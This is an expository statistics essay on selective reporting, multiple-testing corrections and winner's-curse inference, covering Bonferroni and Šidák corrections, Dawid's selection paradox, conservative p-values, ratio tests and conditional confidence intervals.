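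*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding more of them. In the worked example, the best of 20 results still slightly favors a moderate effect. The reader should discount it by an amount that depends on $N$.

The blog post *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* (2014) applies the same reasoning to honest scientists. Alice measures several quantities and publishes her likelihood ratio for each one that shows an effect worth mentioning. For the others, she reports only that there wasn't enough evidence. Her own conclusions depend on her data alone. Bob, who has only her papers, also needs to know how often she finds strong evidence when there is an effect and when there isn't. If he uses only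 the likelihood ratios she publishes, he will end up believing in every effect, real or not.

Suppose Alice tells Bob only whether she found strong evidence, which she does 80% of the time when there is an effect and 5% of the time when there isn't. Bob's likelihood ratio for a positive report is then 80/5, or 16, however strong her data were. Alice doesn't need these rates to analyze her own data, but they are part of Bob's likelihood.

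### Hunting for significance

Some statisticians reject the first premise but reach the same conclusion. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, judge evidence by error probabilities. They count data as strong evidence against a null hypothesis only if a less extreme result would have been very probable had the hypothesis been true.

In one of their examples, an investigator tests 20 independent sets of data and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. By their principle, this result is not evidence against the null hypothesis, because 20 tests of pure noise would produce a smallest p-value that low 64% of the time. They are concerned with this particular result rather than with how many false claims the investigator makes over a career.

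Mayo and Cox don't object to searching itself. They compare the investigator with police who check a DNA specimen against a database, one person at a time, until someone matches. In the police search, each mismatch strengthens the case against the person who matches, because there is a real source to find and the mismatch rules out another candidate.

The strength of the case depends on the error rate and on who else could be the source. Suppose that any of ten million people could have left the specimen, the true source always matches, and one in a million other people matches by accident. If one person has been tested and matches, the probability that this person is the source is about 9%. The probability is 10% if this person is the only match among a million people tested, and 50% if they are the only match among nine million. Testing more people therefore makes a lone match more convincing,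 unlike running more significance tests, which makes the best p-value less convincing.

Methods based on error probabilities can disagree with those based on likelihoods even when nothing is hidden. The forum post *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* considers a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. If the experimenter planned six tosses, the one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. If the experimenter planned to toss until the first tail, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. The likelihood is $f^5(1-f)$ under both plans, where $f$ is the coin's probability of heads, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both.

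By the same reasoning, a Bayesian with a sound prior doesn't need to correct for a clinical trial that stopped early, as long as the experimenter reports every toss or every patient. As a commenter on the post points out, someone who tosses ten coins and shows only the heads will mislead a Bayesian as easily as anyone else.

### The case against adjusting

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman with the clearest objection to adjustment. Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, argues that stricter thresholds avoid some false alarms only by missing more real effects. In his view, routine adjustment assumes that chance is the first explanation to consider for whatever we observe, while science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He also thinks scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be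 wrong. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, add that people often doubt a finding because of its context when they should examine the methods that produced it.

As Rothman says, correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. If a single test at the 0.05 level detects an effect 80% of the time, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers that to 37%.

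Whether Rothman's policy is sensible depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose we test 1,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 level, with an 80% chance of detecting each real effect. If half of the effects are real, we can expect 400 correct findings and 25 false ones, and the policy looks sensible. If only ten are real, we can expect eight correct findings and about 50 false ones. We can't tell which situation we are in from the claim that nature follows laws, because a lawful world may still contain very few links between foods and cancer.

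*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) makes a more precise objection. Suppose a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics, and the p-values are 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. The claim "there is a difference in at least one subject" has three chances to be wrong, so it requires a stricter threshold. The claim "there is a difference in biology" rests on one test, and Rubin thinks that test's chance of a false alarm stays at 5% even if the researcher runs millions of others. In Rubin's view, researchers who correct for several tests but make only separate claims lose statistical power unnecessarily.

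Goeman (2022), in a review of Rubin's earlier paper *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, replies that corrections limit the chance that a study makes any false claim, whichever of its hypotheses are true, and were never just for "at least one" claims. In the cartoon Goeman uses as an example, scientists test 20 colors of jelly bean for a link with acne. Without correction, the chance of at least one false claim is 64% if no color causes acne and still 60% if two colors do. Frane similarly answers Rothman that the Bonferroni correction works even if only some of the null hypotheses are true.

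Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical because it would allow a researcher to claim, on the same evidence, that teal jelly beans cause acne but not that at least one color does.

Rubin is right about the error rate of a hypothesis named in advance. But readers see a headline about teal jelly beans only because teal passed the test. If no color causes acne, every such headline is false, even though each test had only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Goeman accepts that unadjusted tests could be defensible if a paper presented all 20 colors with equal emphasis. Mayo and Cox take a similar view of experiments designed to answer several questions. They see a problem only when someone drops most of the questions and keeps those with the smallest p-values.

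None of this helps a developer who tests one hypothesis on 20 datasets and publishes the best result. That developer will reject a single null hypothesis if any of the 20 tests is significant, and Rubin does require a correction in that case.

### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian inference seems to need no adjustment for selection. Because a posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity of interest beforehand or picked it because its result was the highest. Dawid found this uncomfortable, because the Bayesian answer can closely match an unadjusted classical answer that is generally considered wrong.

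Suppose the developer tests 20 different methods once each, instead of testing one method 20 times. Each method independently has a 50% chance of working, with $\mu = 1$ if it does, and method 7 has the best result, $z = 2.5$. The likelihood again has a factor for each of the other 19 results being below 2.5, but those factors now depend only on the other methods' effects, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The ratio is 7.4, and the probability that method 7 works is 88%, the same as if the developer had tested only method 7. When all 20 trials test one method, the factors depend on that method's effect and don't cancel.

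*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drugs. True effects have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so the best estimate of a drug's effect is one-fifth of its observed result. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, picking one at random from some groups and the highest scorer from others. The slope relating true effects to observed results was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest scorers. Shrinkage had already removed the winner's curse, so knowing that a drug was the best of ten didn't change the estimate of its effect.

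This works because the prior distribution contains a lot of information. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, compares having such a prior to having already seen thousands of drugs, each measured in an enormous sample. Nine more noisy results would then hardly matter. But Senn says a Bayesian must allow for the selection if someone takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports the best group.

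If the analyst doesn't know how good this class of drugs is in general, the other drugs' results help estimate the effect of any one of them. Suppose one drug scores 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. With independent priors centered on zero, the estimate for the drug that scored 3 is 2. If a quarter of the prior variance lies between drugs of the same class and the rest between classes, Senn's formula gives 1.78 with four other drugs and 1.67 with 99. If three-quarters lies within the class, the estimates rise to 2.08 and 2.19, because the other drugs' average of 1 suggests that the whole class is better than expected. Given these numbers, the estimate is the same whether or not the drug that scored 3 had the highest score.

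Choosing a vague prior to avoid the problem makes matters worse. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most extreme results. With the true prior, 95% intervals contained the true effect for 95.3% of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible, the intervals contained it for 95.1% of all cases but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain that such a prior puts most of its weight on large effects, for which selection hardly matters, so it isn't neutral under selection.

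Even a correct prior isn't enough if the selection acts on repeated results from the same source. Yekutieli gives an example in which students' true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, exam scores add noise of variance 1, and only scores above zero count. If students who fail simply drop out, the best estimate for a student who scored 1 is 0.5, the same as without selection. The students who pass have flattering scores, but they are also abler than average, and the two effects cancel. Now suppose that students can resit until they pass. Weak students then appear with high scores too, and the best estimate for a score of 1 drops to about 0.1. The posterior in this case is

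$$\pi(\theta \mid y) \propto \frac{\pi(\theta)\,f(y;\theta)}{P(\text{selected} \mid \theta)},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $f(y;\theta)$ the ordinary likelihood. Dividing by the probability of selection raises the weight of low abilities, which rarely produce a passing score at any one attempt. Rasines and Young recommend this adjusted version in general, since it is often unclear which kind of selection took place.

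A reporter who tries one method on many datasets is like the student who resits an exam. Dawid's argument is sound for an analyst who has all the results and a credible prior, but the reporter's readers don't have all the results. In a comment accompanying Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warns that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the prior, and that a conventional prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

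### When more tests make the smallest p-values more reliable

Searching more widely can make the top results more trustworthy. *The more you test, the more you find* (Vsevolozhskaya, Kuo and colleagues, 2016) studies genetic searches in which every variant has the same small chance of a real association. As the number of tests grows, the probability that the smallest p-value belongs to a real association approaches 1.

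They illustrate this with published effect size estimates for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, treating an association as real if it changes the odds of disease by more than about 1%.

| Number of tests | Chance that the smallest p-value is a real association | Average true odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 81% | 1.15 |
| 500,000 | 99.5% | 1.22 |

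Another simulation included only studies in which no p-value passed the Bonferroni threshold. With a million tests, the smallest p-value still belonged to a real association about 92% of the time, and the 50th smallest about 35% of the time.

These results are consistent with the earlier arithmetic. With more tests, the smallest p-value gets smaller, and large real effects have more chances to appear. If the effects are independent, Dawid's argument implies that the probability that a p-value of a given size reflects a real effect doesn't depend on the number of tests. The higher share of real effects occurs only among the few smallest p-values, not among all those below a fixed cut-off. A million tests at the 0.05 level still produce about 50,000 false alarms if nearly all the null hypotheses are true.

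The share of real effects among the hypotheses tested must also not fall too fast as the number of tests grows. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues show that the probability still approaches 1 if the share falls as slowly as one over the logarithm of the number of tests. It approaches zero if the share falls as one over the number of tests, so that the expected number of real effects stays fixed while the number of false leads grows. That could happen if researchers test their plausible ideas first and then move on to arbitrary ones. The tests must also have similar power. The main results assume independent tests, although the usual correlation between neighboring variants mainly lowers the effective number of trials.

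The developer with a useless method can't benefit from any of this, because there are no real effects among the trials to find.

### When the best result is more informative than a random one

A reader who knows $N$ may learn more from the best of $N$ trials than from one trial chosen at random. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) study someone who must accept or reject a treatment after seeing one result, which is either chosen at random or the highest of $N$. The true effect is either low or high, and the noise has a known distribution.

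With normal noise, the highest of $k$ results is always more useful than a randomly chosen one, and its advantage grows with $k$. The best of 20 results is too high by 1.87 on average, but the reader can correct for that. After the correction, the best result is more precise, because its standard deviation is only 0.53, compared with 1 for a random result. If $\mu = 1$, a test at the 0.05 level detects the effect 26% of the time from one random trial and 52% of the time from the best of 20, when the test on the best result uses the correct threshold of 2.80.

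This is compatible with the finding that $z = 2.5$ is weaker evidence when it is the best of 20. The likelihood ratio compares two ways of getting the same value, whereas Di Tillio and colleagues compare how well the reader decides on average over all the values that might occur. That average includes best results well above 2.5, which a method that works will often produce.

The conclusion reverses with exponential noise, where selection always harms the reader, and more so as $k$ grows. Very large errors are common enough that the best result varies more than a random one. If a single result has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 has a standard deviation of 1.26. The Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially, is the boundary between the two cases. The best of $k$ Gumbel results has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by $\ln k$, so a reader who subtracts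 $\ln k$ is exactly as well off as with a random result. For some other kinds of noise, the answer depends on how bad each type of mistake is and on what the reader believed beforehand.

The reader benefits only if they know both $k$ and the shape of the noise. Even with normal noise, the best result is a poor substitute for the complete set. If $\mu = 1$, the average of all 20 results detects the effect 99.8% of the time.

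### Results that anyone can check

Selection doesn't weaken the evidence for a result if readers can verify it without knowing how it was found. The clearest example is a computer-checked proof. If a checker accepts a wrong proof with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that it accepts at least one of $N$ wrong proofs is at most $N\epsilon$. For a reliable checker, $\epsilon$ is practically zero, so the theorem is as certain after thousands of failed attempts as after none.

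On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. For a theorem proved this way, it doesn't matter how many other problems the model failed to solve.

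The number of attempts still matters for judging the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), says the model received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who had only the manuscripts couldn't distinguish this model from one that received 400 problems and succeeded on 93%.

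## Corrections when the number of trials is known

A reader who knows that a published p-value is the smallest of 20 can correct it with Šidák's or Bonferroni's formula alone. Those formulas don't correct an average of several selected results or an estimate of the best result's effect size. Other corrections do, and they differ a good deal in their assumptions and in how many real effects they miss.

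If all 20 trials test the same hypothesis and all the results are available, the best correction is to average them. The methods below are for readers who know $N$ but have only the selected results, or who want to know about the winner among $N$ different options.

### The conservative p-value

Komiyama and Maehara suggest comparing the published average with the averages that the most selective reporter would get from a useless method. A short simulation does this:

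1. Draw $N$ numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Average the $k$ largest.
3. Repeat this many times, say 100,000.
4. Find the share of the simulated averages that are at least as large as the published one.

That share is the conservative p-value. In symbols,

$$p_{\text{con}} = P(\hat\mu_{\text{top}} \ge \bar v),$$

where $\hat\mu_{\text{top}}$ is the simulated average and $\bar v$ the published one. The 2018 paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would give larger improvements larger p-values. Its authors also describe the quantity as the survival function of $\hat\mu_{\text{top}}$, which is the version given here.

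For $k = 1$ the simulation reproduces Šidák's formula. With 100,000 repetitions, an estimated p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.0007. Estimating very small p-values takes far more repetitions.

The ten best of 30 results from a useless method typically average 1.06, which has an ordinary p-value of 0.0004 but a conservative one of about 0.5. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the average has to reach about 1.46 with the correction, compared with 0.52 without it. An average of 1.46 has an ordinary p-value of about two in a million. The correction would also have prevented the claim that logistic regression beats gradient boosting. The ordinary p-value for the five best of 66 datasets was 0.0026, but the conservative one is about 0.99, because the top five of 66 null results nearly always look better than that.

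The simulation assumes that the results are independent and normal with a known variance, and that $N$ is right. It doesn't assume that the reporter actually published the top $k$. Any other choice gives a lower average, so the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ whatever the reporter did. (Komiyama and Maehara leave open the case where the reader has to estimate the variance.)

The cost falls mainly on honest reporters. The table shows how often each test detects a real effect at the 0.05 level.

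| What the developer publishes | Test | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets chosen in advance | Ordinary | 47% | 94% |
| Ten datasets chosen in advance | Conservative | 0.1% | 7% |
| The best ten of 30 | Conservative | 67% | 99% |
| All 30 | Ordinary | 86% | over 99.9% |

With a true effect of half a standard deviation, a developer who picked ten datasets before running anything almost never passes the conservative test, while one who ran 30 and kept the best ten passes two times out of three. The correction is therefore reasonable when the reader is confident that the results were selected, but it is a poor general precaution. Publishing all 30 results is better in either case.

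Komiyama and Maehara's third theorem describes the loss for an honest reporter. Let $r = k/(N+1)$. If the $k$ results are an unselected sample and

$$\mu \le \bar\Phi^{-1}(r) - \bar\Phi^{-1}(\delta),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the conservative p-value exceeds $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ below one half. The proof compares the published average with the $k$-th largest null result. That result exceeds $\bar\Phi^{-1}(r)$ more than half the time, and the average of the top $k$ is larger still. A published average below $\bar\Phi^{-1}(r)$ therefore has a conservative p-value above one half. (The printed condition $N_P < 2N_A$ always holds. The proof needs $k$ to be less than about half of $N$, so the 2 is probably on the wrong side.)

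For ten results out of 30 and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on $\mu$ is $0.46 - 1.64$, or about $-1.2$. Because this limit is negative, the theorem doesn't show that the test misses any positive effect. The limit is positive only if $r$ is smaller than $\delta$. For ten results out of 1,000, it is 0.68.

Both figures greatly understate the loss because the proof uses the weakest of the top $k$ results instead of their average and treats the published average as no less noisy than a single result. A direct calculation shows that, for ten out of 30, the conservative test misses any true effect up to about 0.94 at least 95% of the time. The ordinary test would detect an effect of 0.9 in 89% of cases. For ten out of 1,000, the conservative test misses effects up to about 2.4.

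### Requiring a minimum improvement

Another approach is to keep the ordinary test but ask for more than a positive effect. The reader sets a minimum improvement $\mu_{\text{gap}}$ and tests whether the true effect exceeds it:

$$p = \bar\Phi\big((\bar v - \mu_{\text{gap}})\sqrt{k}\big).$$

With a high enough minimum, even the top $k$ results of a useless method will fail. Komiyama and Maehara's fourth theorem guarantees this with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

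$$\mu_{\text{gap}} \ge 3\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + 7\sqrt{2\ln\frac{eN}{k}} + \frac{\pi}{2k}.$$

For ten results out of 30 and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $7.3 + 14.3 + 0.2$, or about 22 standard deviations. The best ten of 30 null results average 1.06. A minimum of 0.94 would be enough, because the ordinary test adds 0.52, which brings the cut-off to 1.46, the same as for the conservative p-value. At matching error rates the two corrections are the same test, so a high enough minimum doesn't save any power.

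The theorem's proof starts from the earlier bound on ranked p-values that counts groups of trials, and replaces the binomial coefficient with a simpler expression:

$$P(p_{(i)} \le q) \le \binom{N}{i}q^i \le \left(\frac{eN}{i}\right)^i q^i.$$

The proof allows each of the $k$ ranks an error of $\delta/k$ and solves for $q$. This gives a lower bound on each ranked p-value and thus an upper bound on each published result. When ten results out of 30 are published, the upper bound is 3.84 for the largest and 1.46 for the tenth largest.

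The average of the ten ceilings is about 2.2, compared with a true 95% limit of 1.46 on the published average. Part of the excess comes from overcounting, because when several groups of ten trials all fall below $q$, the bound counts each group. As a result, the bound puts the 0.5% point of the tenth smallest p-value at 0.072, while the exact value is 0.137. The bound also allows all ten results to reach their ceilings at once, which practically never happens.

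Even so, 2.2 is a tenth of 22, and the rest of the looseness comes from the algebra after the binomial step. Replacing the normal cut-offs with the simpler expression $\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$ raises 2.2 to 2.9. The proof then splits square roots of sums into sums of square roots and collects the leftovers in the coefficients 3 and 7. (The last line of the proof is not even valid for ten out of 30, where the line before it gives about 23.)

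A shorter argument gives a better answer. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible selections, and for a useless method each has an average that is normal with variance $1/k$. Adding up their chances gives

$$P(\text{some selection averages more than } t) \le \binom{N}{k}\bar\Phi(t\sqrt{k}) \le \left(\frac{eN}{k}\right)^k e^{-kt^2/2}.$$

Setting the last expression equal to $\delta$ shows that, for any $\alpha$ up to one half, a minimum improvement of

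$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{eN}{k} + \frac{2}{k}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

is always enough. For ten out of 30 this is 2.2. It is never larger than the theorem's own expression, so it also repairs the proof.

The same argument gives a correction that needs only a calculator, not a simulation. The reader multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible selections. With $k = 1$ this is Bonferroni's correction. When ten results are selected out of 30, the multiplier is about 30 million and the published average has to reach 1.87, which is stricter than the simulated cut-off of 1.46.

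Any such minimum must rise with $N/k$, though only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log(N/k)}$. Komiyama and Maehara consider choosing $\mu_{\text{gap}}$ the main practical difficulty, since a high value discards smaller real improvements and a low one admits results that look good only because they were selected. The value of 0.5 in their simulation is too low to prevent this by itself, because the best ten of 30 null results still pass more than half the time. They use it only together with a check on fresh data.

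### Comparing the winner with the runner-up

Suppose now that 20 different methods get one trial each, and the reader wants to test the method with the smallest p-value. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives a test that divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and compares the ratio with $\alpha$. The test doesn't use the number of methods.

To see why this works, let $p_j$ be the winner's p-value and $m$ the smallest of the other 19. If method $j$ does nothing, $p_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $m$. Learning that method $j$ won tells us only that $p_j$ is below $m$, so $p_j$ is now uniform between 0 and $m$. Hence

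$$P(p_j \le \alpha m \mid p_j < m) = \frac{\alpha m}{m} = \alpha.$$

The derivation makes no assumption about whether the other 19 methods work. It requires only that their results are independent of the winner's.

The ratio test and Šidák's correction can easily disagree. Here are two cases with $N = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Smallest p-value | Runner-up | Ratio | Smallest after Šidák's correction |
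|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.013 (significant) | 0.077 (not significant) |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.020 (significant) |

Šidák's correction compares the smallest p-value with what would be expected by chance from the best of 20, while the ratio test compares it with the runner-up's p-value. When two methods look good, the strong runner-up weakens the evidence for the best one under the ratio test, although most people would find it encouraging.

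The first case is unusual. If the other 19 methods had exactly no effect, their p-values would all exceed 0.30 only about once in 900 attempts. If each were one standard deviation worse than the old method, this would happen 29% of the time. Sood notes that, in general, the ratio test can beat Šidák's correction only if some of the null p-values are conservative, meaning they tend to be larger than uniform ones. When the other 19 are uniform, the smallest averages 0.05, so the winner has to be below about 0.0025, almost exactly Šidák's cut-off of 0.00256.

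The ratio test is a bad choice for someone who runs one method on many datasets, because if the method works, it works on the runner-up's dataset too. With 20 trials and $\mu = 1$, the ratio test detects the effect about 12% of the time, compared with 52% for testing the best result with Šidák's correction.

A conservative p-value for the winner keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ if its density never decreases between 0 and 1, because its distribution function $F$ is then convex and starts at zero, so $F(\alpha m)$ is at most $\alpha F(m)$. One-sided tests of a method that is worse than the old one satisfy this density condition, and Sood shows that most standard tests do.

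Tests on discrete data don't automatically satisfy this condition. Suppose each trial is ten tosses of a fair coin and the runner-up got eight heads, with a p-value of 0.055. The winner must have nine or ten heads, and the ratio of its p-value to the runner-up's is below 0.05 only for ten. Of the 11 equally likely sequences with nine or ten heads, one has ten, so the false alarm rate is 9.1%. Sood addresses this by adding randomness to make the p-values continuous.

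The reader can apply this test without knowing $N$, but needs the true runner-up, because a reporter who publishes the best result with a mediocre one in place of the runner-up will pass easily.

The idea extends to longer lists. If the developer with a useless method publishes the ten smallest p-values and also the eleventh, dividing the ten by the eleventh gives ordinary uniform draws, and the reader can apply any standard test to them. Brilhante and colleagues did much the same with their 25 published p-values, except that they had to estimate the ceiling. When the trials test different methods, Sood also lets the reader continue down the list, comparing the second p-value with the third and so on until a ratio fails the test. The chance of any false claim stays at or below $\alpha$.

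### Mixing the two tests

A reader can get some of the benefit of both tests by splitting the permitted error. Three economists, Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, proposed a hybrid method of this kind for normal data, and Sood rewrites it in terms of p-values. Choose $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$, let $\beta_N = 1-(1-\beta)^{1/N}$ be Šidák's cut-off at level $\beta$, and declare the winner significant if

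$$p_{(1)} \le c\,p_{(2)} + (1-c)\,\beta_N, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

This is the ratio test when $\beta = 0$ and Šidák's when $\beta = \alpha$. An even split, $\beta = 0.025$, gives a cut-off of 0.0089 in the first case above and 0.0013 in the second, so both winners pass. With the more common choice of $\beta = \alpha/10$, only the first passes. The reader has to fix $\beta$ beforehand.

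Sood proves that the hybrid method always does at least as well as running Šidák's test at level $\beta$ and the ratio test at level $\alpha-\beta$ and accepting a result that passes either, but found no setting where it did substantially better.

*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* deals with close runners-up differently, by adding noise before choosing the winner. In its default version, each p-value $p$ produces two new ones. One of them, chosen by a coin toss, equals $\sqrt p$, and the other equals $\sqrt p$ times a fresh uniform random number. If $p$ is uniform, the two new values are independent and uniform. The analyst picks the winner using the first values and can then test it with its second value as though no selection had happened.

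A more powerful version of the test uses the winner's original p-value. It always accepts a winner with $p \le \alpha^2$, or 0.0025 at the usual level, however close the runner-up is, so the winner with 0.001 in the second case would pass. But the noise may make a different result win. If the only two p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, the smaller would win only 81% of the time.

### Confidence intervals for the winner

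The winner's curse also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated many candidates with no real differences and built a 90% interval around each winner. These intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time. Coverage was 78% with a moderately strong real effect and 89% with a strong one, because the best candidate then wins nearly every time and selection hardly matters.

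The simplest method is to widen every candidate's interval until there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true values. This covers the winner, however it was chosen. With Bonferroni's correction and a known standard error, the interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side for 20 candidates, 3.48 for 100 and 4.06 for 1,000, compared with 1.96 for a single candidate. The width grows slowly, and the method works under any dependence between the candidates. Its weakness is that hopeless candidates widen the intervals as much as serious ones.

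Neufeld and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that Bonferroni intervals are least reliable when the wrong candidate wins. They simulated one candidate with a true effect of 4 standard errors and the rest with no effect, using Bonferroni intervals at the 90% level. The winner's interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall. It always did when the truly best candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when another candidate won, because the wrong candidate wins only when its result is unusually high.

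They therefore prefer conditional coverage, which requires the interval to contain the true value in 90% of the repetitions in which that particular candidate wins. This guarantee is stronger, because averaging over the possible winners also gives 90% coverage overall. I think it suits a hospital that has adopted one of ten models and wants to know how accurate that model is. It matters much less to a reader who sees a method's result on its best dataset, because the claim is about the method and it is incidental which dataset came out best.

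Conditional intervals can be extremely wide, and turning the ratio test into a lower limit shows why. For normal results, the 95% lower limit on the winner's true effect is the value at which a result at least as high as the winner's would be one-twentieth as likely as one at least as high as the runner-up's. The distance from the winner's result down to that limit depends only on the winner's lead over the runner-up.

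| Lead over the runner-up, in standard errors | Distance from the winner down to the 95% lower limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 30 |

Šidák's correction puts the lower limit 2.8 standard errors below the best of 20 results, so the conditional limit is higher only if the best result leads the second-best by more than about 1.2 standard errors. Among 20 equally good methods, the lead averages 0.46 standard errors. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that two-sided conditional intervals have infinite expected length.

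The conditional method can do even worse with other distributions. Sood drew pairs of failure times from a dataset on 100 car engines, modeled them as exponential, and computed a lower limit on the failure rate of the engine that broke down first. In all 1,000 draws, the conditional limit was zero, which is uninformative, while the simultaneous method always gave a positive limit. Neufeld and colleagues accept that requiring conditional coverage sometimes removes nearly all power and that overall coverage may then be the more realistic goal.

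The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey prevents the interval from becoming infinite. As *Valuing Winners* explains, it combines the conditional interval with a wide simultaneous one that covers all candidates. For 20 candidates, with a tenth of the permitted 5% error allocated to the simultaneous interval, the result can't extend more than about 3.7 standard errors from the winner's estimate. However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible winners. The method also needs roughly normal estimates with a known or estimable covariance, and its interval remains slightly wider than an ordinary one even when the winner is far ahead.

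Zrnic and Fithian also aim for overall coverage, but with much weaker assumptions. Their "zoom correction" starts from simultaneous intervals and concentrates the permitted error on the candidates that could plausibly be the best. Its simple version works like a Bonferroni correction that counts only those candidates, and it allows any dependence among the results. If five of 20 candidates are close together and the other 15 are extremely far behind, the interval shrinks from 3.02 standard errors on either side to about 2.58. If the winner is far ahead of all the others, it approaches the ordinary 1.96.

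However, the zoom correction improves on Bonferroni only when other candidates are very far behind the winner. The simple version gives exactly the Bonferroni lower limit unless some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni half-width, which is about 12 standard errors with 20 candidates. The upper limit starts to improve at about six standard errors. For a group of broadly similar methods, the zoom correction therefore gives the same interval as Bonferroni.

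The zoom correction did better than Bonferroni's on a set of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. Zrnic and Fithian asked which models could truly be the best, at the 90% confidence level. By average win rate, Bonferroni's correction left nine candidates and the zoom correction left six. By a score that accounts for each opponent's strength, Bonferroni's left two and the zoom correction left one. The six candidates by win rate included an early version of GPT-3.5, presumably because it had faced weaker opponents.

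*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) achieves conditional coverage with much shorter intervals by choosing the winners partly at random. A candidate's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score, so the top scorer usually wins, but one with a close score sometimes does. Because the analyst sets these chances, the probability of selection is known exactly for every possible set of results. Weighting the normal distribution by that probability gives the correct interval directly.

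The user chooses how much loss in score to accept. By default, the expected loss is at most one standard deviation of the candidates' scores. When one winner is chosen from 20 candidates, this default makes a candidate 20 times as likely to be chosen as another that scores one standard deviation lower.

In simulations that selected the top three candidates, the older conditional intervals were 452.5% longer than those from the randomized method when the third and fourth candidates were close, and 98.9% longer when they were well separated. Using half the data for selection and the other half for estimation gave intervals of similar length, but the selected candidates were noticeably worse. The randomized method requires randomness in the selection itself, so it can't correct the estimate for a winner already chosen without it.

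## When the number of trials is hidden

Most of these corrections require $N$, which readers seldom know and the reporter may not know either. Someone who tries a few ways of cleaning the data and picks the most sensible-looking one rarely counts the attempts, and may not think of them as trials.

### Flexible analysis

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used a real experiment on 20 students to show that this can make even an impossible effect look significant. Some students listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" and the others to an instrumental piece. The paper accurately reported that, after adjusting for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, according to their own dates of birth (p = 0.040).

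Such results come from decisions that researchers make after seeing some of the data, such as when to stop collecting it, which observations to exclude and what to control for. Most of these decisions are defensible. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles to see which reaction times the researchers had discarded as too fast. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, others dropped anything more than two standard deviations below the mean, and others used fixed limits from 100 to 300 milliseconds. A researcher who hopes for an effect can sincerely come to believe that the rule that produces it is the right one.

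They simulated four common practices on random data with no effect, starting from two groups of 20 people. The last column of the table shows how many independent trials would give the same false alarm rate at the 0.05 level, calculated by inverting Šidák's formula.

| What the researcher can choose | False alarms at 0.05 | False alarms at 0.01 | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
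| B: whether to add ten people per group | 7.7% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| C: whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% | 2.7% | 2.4 |
| D: which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% | 7.2 |
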